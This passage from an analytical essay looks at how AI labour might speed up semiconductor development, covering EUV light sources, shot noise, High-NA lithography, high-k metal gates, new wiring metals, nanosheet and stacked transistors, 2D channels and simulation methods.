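For at least the first ten years, hardly anybody needed EUV. The American roadmap of the 1990s scheduled 100 nm features for 2007, about 20 years after the reviewers had dismissed them. Immersion and multi-patterning then delayed the need further. They also raised the standard that EUV had to meet, since 193 nm light sources could support 200 wafers an hour when EUV could not yet reliably reach 100. This delay disappears in the reconstruction case, but in the actual history faster thinking might even have lengthened it by helping engineers get more out of the old machines.

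Doubts about EUV also limited its funding. *The Fab visualizations*, an anonymous online history, describes a 1996 threat to end the Energy Department's support, a year before the chipmakers stepped in with funding. ASML's small team of 2001 took five years to ship a prototype, and a larger team might have been quicker. Cheap AI labour would have helped, but somebody would still have had to pay for the mirrors and lasers.

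Most of the unsolved physics was in the light source, and more thinking would have helped most there. I-Connect007 reports that ASML and Livermore modelled tin plasmas on supercomputers to find ways to raise the power. AI workers could have run and interpreted many more of these simulations, and might have settled on the pre-pulse years earlier. But from 2011 to early 2016, steady power rose 21-fold, while the share of laser energy converted to EUV rose only about sixfold. The remaining factor of more than three came from stronger lasers and steadier operation, which required new hardware.

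Precision manufacturing is harder to speed up by thought alone. A manufacturer can know that a mirror needs alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and still be unable to deposit them evenly across a large curved surface. Zeiss had to develop its methods for making the mirrors alongside its methods for measuring them, because it couldn't correct errors too small to measure. AI could design better instruments, but somebody would still have to build them and then polish and coat the mirrors.

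Engineers spent much of the time after 2010 testing on full-size machines. A weak source does not produce the heat and debris of a strong one, so they could find some problems only at full power. Collector life was slow to test for the same reason. Benschop recalled that chipmakers then needed one or two nodes to learn to use the machines, because the mask, resist, chip-design software and machine all affect one another. AI could have reduced the number of trials by choosing them better. It could also have arranged more of them in parallel, as Cymer's engineers did when they tested a new starting laser on an old set of amplifiers before the new set was ready.

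An AI in the reconstruction case would already know about tin droplets, the pre-pulse and hydrogen, so it could skip the cylinders, tapes and jets. It would still have to make the mirrors and run the source long enough to learn which parts wear out.

### Shot noise and resists

Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that lands on a small area varies at random. Engineers call this variation photon shot noise. Wu and colleagues give the average number as

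N = D × A × λ / (h × c)

where D is the dose (the light energy per unit of area), A is the area, λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The typical random variation is √N photons, or 1/√N as a share of the average.

An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, compared with 6.4 for a 193 nm photon. The same dose therefore contains a fourteenth as many photons, which makes the relative variation in their number almost four times as large (√14 ≈ 3.7).

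At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or about 20 EUV photons per square nanometre, a square 13 nm wide gets about 3,400 photons on average, with a typical variation of 1.7 percent. A square 8 nm wide gets only about 1,300, and the variation rises to 2.8 percent. Because a chip has billions of features, even rare large deviations matter. Among ten billion 8 nm squares, more than a thousand would get at least 14 percent too little light, while critical features tolerate errors of only a few percent. Real resists absorb only some of the photons, which makes the variation larger, though chemical reactions that spread through the resist average out part of it. The remaining variation can cause a rough line, a missing hole or two lines that touch.

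Halving the relative variation from shot noise takes four times the light dose, so each exposure takes four times as long unless the source is stronger. The years spent making sources stronger therefore also went toward improving print quality. No amount of thinking can remove shot noise, but better resists could make more use of each photon.

The usual type of resist is chemically amplified. A photon releases an acid, and when the fab heats the wafer, each acid molecule sets off many reactions. The resist therefore needs less light, but the acid drifts and blurs the edges of the pattern. Other types don't use this acid, and some of them contain metals that absorb more EUV light.

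Wu and colleagues review recent attempts to reduce defects with stiffer resist molecules, acids that drift less, more even coating, and machine learning that predicts defects and corrects the process. They conclude that none of these is enough alone, because changing the resist also changes the best settings for exposing, heating and developing it. They propose a control loop that would adjust all of these together, but it is still a plan. AI could search through candidate molecules quickly, but engineers would still have to print and inspect billions of features to find out whether a resist fails once in a billion.

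### High-aperture EUV

Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest feature by 40 percent, so almost three times as many fit in the same area. At the same dose, each feature gets about a third as many photons. The image also stays sharp over a smaller depth, so fabs must use thinner resist, which absorbs even fewer photons.

The wide cone of light also causes problems at the mask, so the new optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A standard mask therefore prints only half the usual area, and a large chip needs two exposures that meet precisely in the middle. This stitching cuts the output of ASML's newest model from 175 wafers an hour to 125, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* (2026). Larger masks would make stitching unnecessary, but ASML and TSMC (2026) expect a pilot line for them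 only by 2031 and production readiness by 2033.

In July 2026, Intel began shipping processors with some layers printed on high-aperture machines. In *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, Cutress (2026) reports seeing the first of these machines at Intel's Oregon site in April 2024, just after it was installed. It therefore took 27 months to reach production. The earlier generation took about nine years after Samsung received a machine in 2010. ASML had planned for high-aperture production in 2025, so this generation was about one year late, compared with 13 years for the earlier one.

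The comparison suggests how much time a working light source and experienced customers save. It also presents the new machines too favorably, because the chips do not yet depend on their finer resolution. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel can print the same layers on the older machines.

By September 2026, ten of the machines were running at four customers, according to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. Samsung plans to use them for memory chips by 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*, while TSMC will wait until 2030, probably because older methods are once again still good enough. The next step, an even wider aperture, is due in production only around 2035.

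### Free-electron lasers and shorter wavelengths

A free-electron laser sends electrons at nearly the speed of light between rows of magnets, which make them swerve and give off light. It could supply kilowatts of EUV light without tin, and one laser could serve several lithography machines. The American company xLight plans a prototype for 2028 that would work with ASML's existing machines. In June 2026, xLight received a final award of $150 million towards building the prototype in Albany, New York, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*.

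The case for switching from tin sources to a particle accelerator depends on how much tin sources can still improve. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that after ASML's demonstration, power should no longer limit how many wafers a machine can print. Fabs might still want an accelerator's extra light to reduce shot noise, but they would have to make room for the accelerator, and a fault in a shared source could stop several machines at once.

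Smaller accelerators might reduce the space that free-electron lasers need. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Take a Major Step Toward Smaller, Cheaper Free-Electron Lasers* describes an experiment in which a plasma sped up the electrons within millimetres and the laser ran stably for the first time. But its light had a wavelength of 272 nm, about 20 times that of EUV, and the researchers next aim to inspect chips, not print them.

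Other researchers want to use soft X-rays of about 6.7 nm, half the present wavelength. With the same aperture and k1, features would be half as wide and cover a quarter of the area. Each photon would carry twice the energy, so at the same dose a feature would get an eighth as many photons. The machines would need mirrors made of lanthanum and boron. Wu and colleagues cite work at Johns Hopkins University that found present organic EUV resists would need substantial chemical changes. Nobody has built a complete lithography machine for this wavelength, and the technology has no suppliers.

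## New transistor materials and shapes

Printing smaller transistors is of little use if they no longer switch off properly. Since about 2000, chipmakers have had to change the transistor's materials, and later its shape, to keep it working. Intel took about nine years to bring its new gate insulator from the start of serious work to production, and nearly half of that time came after its researchers had made working transistors.

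### Tunnelling through five atoms

A transistor's gate and channel act like the two plates of a capacitor. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, and a thinner insulator between the two lets the same voltage draw more charge. By 2003 the insulator, a layer of silicon dioxide, was about five atoms thick.

An electron behaves partly like a wave, and at this thickness the wave extends through the insulator. Some electrons therefore reach the other side without enough energy to get over the barrier, an effect known as tunnelling. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), the Intel team's own account, reports that about 100 times as much current leaked through the gate in 2003 processors as in those of 2001.

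A thicker insulator leaks less, but it also weakens the gate's pull on the channel unless its dielectric constant, k, is higher. This number measures how much charge a material lets a given voltage store. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* gives a k of 3.9 for silicon dioxide. Since the stored charge is proportional to k divided by thickness, engineers can compare insulators by their equivalent oxide thickness:

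equivalent oxide thickness = physical thickness × 3.9 / k

For 5 nm of a material with a k of 20, this is 5 × 3.9 / 20 = 0.98 nm. The gate controls the channel as well as it would through about 1 nm of silicon dioxide, but electrons have to tunnel five times as far. Tunnelling falls off roughly exponentially with distance, so the leakage can be far lower.

In practice, a thin layer with a low k, similar to that of silicon dioxide, usually forms where the new material meets the silicon. If this layer is 0.5 nm thick and has 2 nm of the k = 20 material on top, the equivalent thickness is 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89 nm, and more than half of it comes from the thinner layer.

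### Choosing hafnium oxide

*High-kappa gate dielectrics* (2001), a review of candidate materials, listed seven kinds of requirement, including dielectric constant (k), stability, reliability and the quality of the interface with silicon. Many materials did well on some of these requirements, but very few did well on all of them.

Researchers could rule out most candidates without making them. *A Thermodynamic Approach to Selecting Alternative Gate Dielectrics* (2002) used published tables of chemical data to work out which simple oxides and nitrides are stable in contact with silicon at temperatures up to about 1,300 °C, and found that the vast majority are not.

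An insulator needs a high energy barrier as well as a high k, or electrons go over it, so the material with the highest k was not the best choice. *Gate Stack and Silicide Issues in Silicon Processing II*, a conference volume, explains that titanium dioxide and tantalum pentoxide have too low a barrier, so researchers turned to oxides with a medium k. Lanthanum oxide has a k of about 27 and is stable on silicon, but according to *Comprehensive Study of Lanthanum Aluminate High-Dielectric-Constant Gate Oxides for Advanced CMOS Devices*, it is too sensitive to moisture for chip production.

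That left zirconium oxide and hafnium oxide as strong candidates. *Thermodynamic Stability of High-K Dielectric Metal Oxides ZrO2 and HfO2* (2002) reported calculations and experiments that favored hafnium oxide. Zirconium oxide can react with silicon to form silicides, which are compounds of silicon and metal. Under an electron microscope, the zirconium samples had lumps that looked like silicide, but the hafnium interfaces did not. Hafnium oxide's k depends on its crystal structure. *Role of oxygen vacancies in ferroelectric or resistive switching hafnium oxide* puts the k of the ordinary forms at four to five times that of silicon dioxide, or roughly 16 to 20.

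Hafnium oxide still had serious faults. *High dielectric constant oxides* (2004) notes that such materials tend to crystallise and contain many more electronic defects than silicon dioxide, and that little was known about them when the search began.

Intel's researchers tested at least eight materials. They built simple capacitors, which are quicker to make than transistors, and charged and discharged them repeatedly. For two years every material performed badly, because charge got stuck in the capacitors and changed their behavior from one cycle to the next.

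The cause turned out to be the team's two methods of depositing the films, both of which left tiny gaps and pockets that trapped charge. The researchers switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until a single layer of atoms covers it, and then the reaction stops. A pump removes the gas, a second gas reacts with the new layer, and the cycle repeats until the film is thick enough. Hafnium and zirconium oxides were both much more stable when deposited this way.

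This problem came from the film's texture, not its composition, so chemical tables could not have revealed it, and somebody had to make films and measure them. But an AI that compared failures across many laboratories might have identified the deposition method as a possible cause in less than the two years it took.

### Why the gate had to change too

Transistors that Intel made with the new insulator needed too much voltage to turn on, and current moved through them slowly. Both problems came from combining the insulator with the usual gate of polysilicon, which is silicon made up of many small crystals.

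In *Fermi Level Pinning at the PolySi/Metal Oxide Interface*, Hobbs, Fonseca and colleagues traced the high turn-on voltage to bonds between silicon and hafnium atoms where the gate touches the insulator. These bonds hold the energy of the gate's electrons near a fixed level, so engineers can no longer set the turn-on voltage by doping the gate. The Motorola group's follow-up paper, *Fermi level pinning at the polysilicon/metal oxide interface*, found that missing oxygen atoms at the same interface also contribute.

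The slow current was a side effect of the high k. The insulator stores so much charge because its atoms shift easily in an electric field, but they also vibrate easily, and the vibrations knock electrons in the channel off course. Simulations by Intel and others suggested that a gate with many more free electrons would screen the channel from the vibrations. Metal has hundreds of times as many as polysilicon, and experiments confirmed that metal gates solved both problems.

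Logic circuits use two types of transistor. A positive gate voltage turns an n-type transistor on and a p-type transistor off, and the two types need gate metals with different electron energies. No metal had exactly the right energy by itself, so the researchers had to learn to adjust the energy. Intel kept the resulting compositions secret.

The metals also had to survive the rest of the process. Fabs normally built the gate first, then implanted the source and drain and heated the wafer to repair the implant damage. Polysilicon tolerates this heat, but many metals do not. Some companies kept looking for metals that could withstand it. Others tried turning a finished polysilicon gate into a silicide, an approach that nearly everyone had abandoned by late 2006. Intel instead deposited the metal after finishing the source and drain, which many competitors thought too difficult.

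Replacing a layer about a nanometre thick had thus required a new deposition method, two new gate metals and a new order of steps.

### From a working transistor to production

Intel's account dates the start of the search loosely, to the mid or late 1990s. The later milestones are more exact.

| Period | Result at the end | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s to mid-2003 | Research transistors of both types, made with an older process | 5 years |
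| Mid-2003 to late 2004 | Enough evidence to commit the 45 nm node to the new gates | 1.5 years |
| Late 2004 to January 2006 | A working memory chip with more than a billion transistors | 1 year |
| January 2006 to January 2007 | Working processors | 1 year |
| January to late 2007 | Volume production | under 1 year |

The new gates cut leakage through the insulator more than tenfold. Compared with the previous generation, engineers could also either raise current by 25 percent or cut leakage between source and drain more than fivefold.

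Suppose an AI had found the right materials immediately in the late 1990s, but the work after mid-2003 had still taken as long as it did. The project would have taken a little over four years instead of about nine, a compression factor of roughly 2. To shorten it further, the AI would also have had to speed up the development work after mid-2003. In those years Intel's engineers had to make both transistor types on the same wafer, shrink them, and raise yield and reliability to the level a factory needs. They kept changing materials, chemical recipes and process steps, and had to make wafers to test the changes.

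In the reconstruction case, an AI would know from the published record to use hafnium oxide, atomic layer deposition and metal gates deposited last. It would still have to work out the exact metal layers by trial and error, though knowing that a solution exists would shorten the search.

### Copper wiring

The switch from aluminium to copper wires had a similar chain of consequences. Copper conducts better, but its atoms drift through silicon dioxide into the silicon, where they create defects that make transistors leak current. Copper is also hard to etch, because it does not readily form gases that a pump can remove.

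Chipmakers got around both problems with a method called damascene, after an old craft of inlaying metal. They etch a trench in the insulator, line it with a thin barrier that copper cannot cross, fill it with copper by electroplating, and polish away everything above the trench. Switching to copper therefore required barrier materials, plating machines and better polishing. Fabs also had to keep copper away from the tools that handle bare silicon. Around the same time, chipmakers were replacing the insulator between the wires with one with a lower k to reduce interference between neighbouring wires. According to an Intel slide, the company first used copper in its 2001 process.

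The barrier becomes a problem as wires get narrower. If it takes up 2 nm on each side, a trench 40 nm wide is still 90 percent copper, but one 10 nm wide is only 60 percent copper. Electrons also scatter more often from the surfaces of the narrower wire.

*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reports that imec expects ruthenium to start replacing copper between the A14 and A10 nodes ("1.4 nm" and "1 nm"), in the lowest layer of wires. In imec's test process, engineers etch the ruthenium directly and then fill the gaps with insulator, the reverse of the order copper requires. They made two layers of wires spaced 16 nm from one wire to the next, and more than 80 percent worked.

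### From flat transistors to fins and nanosheets

In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel and most strongly controls the silicon directly below it. If engineers make the channel too short, the drain's electric field reaches into it, and current leaks through the deeper silicon even when the transistor is off.

Engineers measure how well a gate controls leakage by the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage that changes the leakage current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, the swing cannot be less than about 60 millivolts. Suppose a transistor turns on at 300 millivolts. With a swing of 60 millivolts, lowering the gate to zero reduces the current by a factor of 10^(300/60), or 100,000. With a swing of 100 millivolts, the factor is only 10^(300/100), or 1,000, so the transistor leaks 100 times as much when it is off.

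A FinFET's gate covers both sides and the top of the upright channel, or fin, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. To make FinFETs, fabs had to learn to etch tall, narrow fins with smooth vertical walls, because current flows along those walls. They also had to fill the spaces between fins with oxide, etch the oxide back to the same depth everywhere, and coat the vertical surfaces evenly.

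Nanosheet transistors, the current form of the gate-all-around design, have several thin sheets of silicon one above another, with the gate around each. Fabs make them roughly as follows:

1. Grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer.
2. Etch the stack into narrow strips and lay a temporary gate across them.
3. Etch back the ends of the silicon-germanium layers and fill the notches with insulating spacers.
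4. Grow the source and drain from the exposed ends of the silicon sheets.
5. Remove the temporary gate and the remaining silicon-germanium, which leaves the sheets suspended.
6. Coat every sheet with the gate insulator and metals.

The fifth step needs an etch that removes silicon-germanium but hardly touches silicon, although the two are chemically similar. The last step must coat the undersides of the sheets, which a beam of material from above cannot reach. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* (Koch and Patel, 2025) names this as a key reason why nanosheet processes use more atomic layer deposition than FinFET processes. Intel had adopted atomic layer deposition to get a smoother insulator, and nanosheets later required it. Earlier changes can therefore make later ones easier as well as harder.

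### Interfaces, heat and contamination

A material's bulk properties are a poor predictor of how it will work in a transistor. In a film eight atoms thick, a quarter of the atoms are at the top or bottom surface, so roughness and dangling bonds can matter more than the dielectric constant, k.

Defects also have to be extremely rare. Koch and Patel describe an NVIDIA presentation that put the defect rate at less than one per trillion electrical contacts. At exactly one per trillion, about two in five chips with 500 billion contacts would have at least one bad contact. Testing a thousand transistors in a laboratory can show that a new material works, but not that it fails this rarely.

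Silicon gates typically need heating above 800 °C to make them reliable, but the usual copper wiring can take only about 400 °C (Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues, 2026, *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*). Fabs therefore finish the transistors before they add the wires.

Contamination rules further limit the choice of materials, because traces of a metal can spread from one machine to unrelated wafers. Xi and colleagues, most of whom work at imec, found that transistors with experimental channel materials performed worse when made in imec's fab than in small laboratories, even though the fab controls its processes better. They attribute this largely to the fab's tighter restrictions on materials and methods. Its engineers used titanium, tungsten or ruthenium for the contacts, mostly because silicon chips already used them.

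Much of this work is a search for ideas, which AI could probably do much faster. It could screen compounds, explain a strange measurement or find an order of steps that every material survives. It could also check a proposal against heat limits and contamination rules before anyone makes a wafer. But engineers still mostly need physical trials to find out whether a film is smooth enough, sticks to the layer below and has few enough defects.

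### Stacked transistors

The next shape on most roadmaps is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks an n-type and a p-type transistor instead of placing them side by side. Koch and Patel estimate that this increases density about 1.5-fold.

Chipmakers want this because they are running out of room to shrink transistors sideways. According to UDN's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a Taiwanese report on imec's 2026 roadmap, the distance from one gate to the next is about 48 nm today and is due to fall to 42 nm at the A10 node around 2030, then stay there for the next few nodes.

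Companies have already made small circuits with stacked transistors. TSMC demonstrated an inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits, in 2024, and has since shown test circuits of about 1,000 transistors. It has also made what it describes as the smallest working memory cell of this kind (Ohara, 2026, *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露*). Samsung made an inverter and a memory cell in 2025. In 2026 it reduced the distance between gates from 48 to 42 nm, but showed only individual transistors at that spacing (Ohara, 2026, *Samsungが次世代CFETの試作に成功*).

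A fab can build the stack in two ways. The monolithic method etches and processes both transistors together, which requires very deep, narrow structures. The sequential method makes them one after the other with separate masks. This simplifies each step, but the fab has to repeat some steps and flip the wafer twice, which distorts the wafer and makes alignment harder. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* predicts that the monolithic method will reach factories first unless alignment improves.

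The lower transistor is hard to connect to. In 2026 imec improved how it makes contacts from the back of the wafer, mainly by adding an insulating layer under the source and drain early in the process. The share of lower transistors that survived rose from 45 to 85 percent, and their current increased fivefold. This is rapid progress, but a working processor needs a failure rate many orders of magnitude lower than the remaining 15 percent.

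Heat is a problem here too. Chip designers want transistors with several different turn-on voltages, which they can get by adding lanthanum between the hafnium oxide and the thin silicon dioxide below it. The usual method drives lanthanum down through the hafnium oxide at a temperature too high for stacked transistors. Putting it directly on the silicon dioxide avoids the heat, but patterning it there damages that layer. To avoid both problems, imec deposits a very thin layer of hafnium oxide, adds the lanthanum, heats the wafer gently and then deposits the rest of the hafnium oxide. In its test, this shifted the turn-on voltage by only about 30 millivolts.

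Finished chips may also run hotter, because stacking packs more power into each square millimetre and adds unwanted capacitance, which raises the energy used each time a transistor switches. But *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies* (2026) finds that stacked transistors can reach the same target speed at a lower voltage, which reduces power, temperature and ageing. The extra heat therefore depends on whether designers use the new transistors to increase speed or to reduce power.

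TrendForce reports that imec appears to treat backside power as a prerequisite for stacking transistors, so problems with the power wiring could delay stacking too.

In September 2026 imec still thought stacked transistors would most likely arrive from the A7 node onwards, which its roadmap places in 2033. DoNews' *imec推迟CFET商业化时间至2036年0.5nm节点* (2026), a news item the site labels as AI-generated, reports that in November imec's chief executive moved the date to 2036 because of difficulties with yield, heat and compatibility between process steps. The 2036 date needs confirmation from a more reliable source.

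Stacking four transistors would be even harder. *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic* (2026) calculates that a gate shared by all four could be 370 nm tall, and proposes building two on each side of the wafer instead.

### Two-dimensional channels

Some materials form stable sheets a few atoms thick. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide is about 0.7 nm thick, so the gate can control all of it. In simulations by Xi and colleagues, the single layer still worked as a transistor channel with a gate about 4 nm long, while a silicon sheet 4.5 nm thick needed a gate about 12 nm long.

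In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type and p-type transistors made with 2D materials on full-size 300 mm wafers, with 50 nm from one gate to the next (Semiconductor Today, *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors*, 2026). *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94 percent of the devices worked and that the gates were as short as 28 nm. That is still much longer than the gate lengths at which these materials should outperform silicon.

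The process also involved transferring the thin film onto the wafer, which is hard to scale up. Growing good films directly on the wafer can take temperatures above 800 °C. The films also stick poorly, so polishing can peel them off. Gate insulators form unevenly on them because their surfaces have few free bonds for the first layer to attach to. Ion implantation can wreck a sheet this thin. Even routine steps can have unexpected effects, as when TSMC ran a wet patterning step over finished p-type transistors and their turn-on voltage shifted considerably.

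Contact resistance, the electrical resistance where the metal meets the channel, may be the biggest obstacle. Xi and colleagues simulated circuits for the A2 node using the lowest published value, 42 ohm-micrometres, and their basic design reached less than half the target speed. A better layout essentially met the target, but only with contact resistance at or below 10 ohm-micrometres, about a quarter of the record. Resistance in real chips may be higher than the record suggests, since Wong and colleagues note that researchers often measure low contact resistances at higher voltages than real chips would use.

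Thinner channels may not allow denser chips. Xi and colleagues add up the lengths that one transistor needs: 10 nm for the gate, 5 nm for each of two spacers, and 16 nm for the contact. The total is 36 nm for both silicon and the two-dimensional material, because the contact needs the same length in both.

Many researchers thought silicon transistors with gates shorter than about 10 nm would be impractical, but Intel made one with a 6 nm gate that worked well. Koch and Patel expect this to delay the switch to two-dimensional materials, since chipmakers avoid such a risky change while they have an alternative.

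*Chips in the Flatland* (2026) proposes treating the new materials as ready when transistors made from them, with gates shorter than 10 nm, match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures, including current, contact resistance and variation between devices. AI could help most with the contacts, where nobody yet knows which metal and structure will work best, and with designing layouts for thin sheets instead of reusing silicon's. Measuring the variation between devices would still require making many of them.

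## Replacing experiments with simulation

Engineers can already test many ideas on a computer before they make a wafer. Models of atoms can become more accurate through computing alone, but engineers have to fit models of machines and processes to measurements from real wafers. Better simulation can therefore let engineers develop a new process with fewer wafer runs, but it is unlikely to eliminate them.

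The main kinds of model form a rough chain, since the output of one can serve as the input of the next.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum calculation | Types and positions of atoms | Energies, forces and electronic properties |
| Machine-learned force field | The same, plus quantum calculations to learn from | Movements of thousands of atoms |
| Plasma reactor | Gas pressure, voltage, frequency and chamber shape | Density and energy of the particles near the wafer |
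| Feature shape | Particles reaching the surface, width of the opening, etching time | Depth and profile of a trench |
| Device | Shape, materials and defects of a transistor | Its performance, variability and lifetime |
| Whole process or factory | All the steps, or the layout of the fab | Expected results, or the flow of wafers |

### Quantum calculations

The Schrödinger equation gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and chemists can use this energy to work out which materials are stable and how they react. But the computation needed to solve the equation grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory (DFT) makes the problem manageable by using the density of electrons at each point in space instead of describing all the electrons jointly. Luise, Huang and colleagues explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) that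 the theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for the part of the energy that comes from quantum interactions between electrons. Researchers choose from hundreds of approximations to it. With the less computationally demanding ones, the computation grows with the cube of the system's size.

To predict reactions reliably, chemists typically need errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the unknown part. Its average error on a standard benchmark is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of approximations that need more computation. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so an error of 2.8 in the barrier would change the predicted rate at room temperature more than 100-fold, compared with about fivefold for an error of 1. The benchmark leaves out transition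 metals such as hafnium and ruthenium, which chipmakers need.

Skala learned mostly from about 400,000 energy differences from slower, more accurate quantum calculations, and it improved as its developers added data. AI could continue this work without making any wafers. In the rediscovery case, AI would first have to invent DFT, which dates from the 1960s, but that also takes only thought and computing.

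Predicting electronic properties is a separate problem. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs to break free and carry current, and it largely determines whether the material conducts or insulates. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, compared calculated and measured gaps for 752 materials. The usual low-compute approximation was off by about 0.9 electronvolts on average, which is a large error given that silicon's gap is 1.1. They trained a neural network to predict the error and tested it five times, each time on 151 materials held out of training. The average error fell to 0.47 electronvolts. Some of the remaining error comes from the measurements, since published values for the same material typically differ by 0.2 electronvolts. Adding more but noisier measurements made the network less accurate.

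The results are better for familiar materials. *The HSE Screened Hybrid and the Band Gap Problem* (2026) gives average errors of 0.17 to 0.18 electronvolts for two good approximations on a selected set of semiconductors. DFT helps narrow the search for new materials, but Luise and colleagues note that computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

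### The NVIDIA and Applied Materials speedups

Applied Materials and the chip designer NVIDIA have moved several kinds of simulation to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing*, a DFT job that took five days on 64 processor cores now takes about two hours on one GPU, a speedup of roughly 55 times. Simulations of feature shapes run up to 35 times as fast, and device simulations up to 10 times. These figures measure computing time rather than development time, and they come from companies that sell the hardware and software.

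Because DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the system's size, a 55-fold speedup allows a system only 3.8 times as large in the same time (3.8³ ≈ 55). The larger benefit is that engineers can run more calculations. Applied Materials says that one step of a chemical process can require thousands of searches for possible reaction paths. A group of 64 cores would take almost 14 years to run a thousand five-day jobs in turn, while one GPU would take 83 days to run a thousand two-hour jobs. AI workers could also set up the calculations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that AI agents can now call NVIDIA's fast solvers as tools.

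### Machine-learned force fields

DFT can follow only a few hundred atoms for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which is too little to simulate etching. Researchers therefore train a neural network on DFT results to predict the force on each atom. A computer uses these forces to calculate where the atoms will be about a femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond) later, then repeats the process. This is much faster than DFT, but the network reproduces the errors in its DFT training data.

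An, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching*, tested this method against experiments. The team, from Seoul National University and the memory maker SK hynix, simulated thousands of ions hitting a 3 nm by 3 nm patch of silicon dioxide or silicon nitride. The amount of silicon removed per ion mostly followed earlier ion-beam experiments, but was somewhat too high for silicon dioxide at low energies. In one such case, the simulated ions removed more than 10 nm of silicon dioxide before a carbon film stopped the etching, compared with 2 nm in the experiment.

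The researchers concluded that this error probably came from how they had treated the gas produced by the reactions. To save time, they had skipped the wait between one ion and the next and assumed that all the gas escaped in the meantime. But much of it formed about 3 nm below the surface, where it could have been trapped. When they let gas escape only from the top 2 nm, the result came much closer to the experiment. However, they had chosen 2 nm arbitrarily, and there were too few experiments to find the right value for each ion and energy.

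Faster computers will not remove the need for such shortcuts soon. *A Lightweight Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potential via Knowledge Distillation* (Oh, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a small force field built for speed. Its fastest version simulates 70,000 atoms for about 0.4 nanoseconds per day on one GPU, so simulating one second of etching would take more than six million years.

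A faster network can still improve accuracy by making larger simulations practical. When Oh and colleagues simulated a patch of 4 square nanometres, the ions removed too much silicon because their energy had too few atoms to spread into. The larger network that had trained the small one was too slow to simulate a bigger patch. The small network could simulate a patch of 9 square nanometres, and its results were closer to the experiments.

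### Plasma reactors and trenches

Etching machines use a plasma to make the ions, so engineers also need to know how the machine's settings affect the plasma. Researchers tried neural networks on plasma etching as early as 1992, according to *Machine learning for advancing low-temperature plasma modeling and simulation* (Trieschmann, Vialetto and Gergs, 2023).

In *AI4Plasma II*, Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard research chamber while varying the gas pressure, voltage, frequency and electrode gap. Each simulation took 5.3 hours of processor time on average. They then trained six types of neural network to predict the results almost immediately. The two most efficient types needed only 100 simulations to predict the whole plasma with a mean error of 2 percent. Predicting ion density near the wafer was harder, and one of those two types needed 1,000 simulations to get within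 5 percent. The researchers reduced that number to 100 by giving more weight in training to regions where positive and negative charges separate.

This shows that a network can reproduce a simulation, but not that the simulation matches a real chamber. The simulation also used pure argon, while production etching uses reactive gases with much more complicated chemistry.

*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, October 2026) calibrated a simulator of the Bosch process against real trenches. This process makes deep trenches by alternating between etching the silicon and coating the walls with a protective polymer. The simulator requires the numbers of ions and neutral particles reaching the surface at each stage, but engineers cannot read these off the machine. The researchers therefore adjusted eight of these numbers until the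 simulated trenches matched electron-microscope images of real cross-sections. A language model suggested new values based on the remaining errors, a statistical model screened further candidates, and the simulator tested the best.

They kept some trenches out of the fitting to test the result.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trenches used for fitting | 12 | 13 |
| Trenches kept for testing | 8 | 8 |
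| Depth error before fitting | 85% | 82% |
| Depth error after fitting | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Wall-angle error before fitting | 6.1° | 4.5° |
| Wall-angle error after fitting | 0.9° | 0.8° |

Ten images were enough for the first recipe. The average depth error fell from 4.3 micrometres with six images to 0.6 with ten, and hardly improved with more. After ten rounds of searching, the combined fitting error was less than half as large with the language model's suggestions as with random changes alone.

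But the test trenches differed from the others only in width and number of etching cycles. Each recipe needed its own calibration, so the experiment does not show that the simulator can predict the effect of changing the pressure or power, which is what an engineer looking for a better recipe most wants to know. The trenches were also at least 3 micrometres wide, more than 200 times the width of the finest lines that a standard EUV machine prints.

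### Patterns, devices and whole processes

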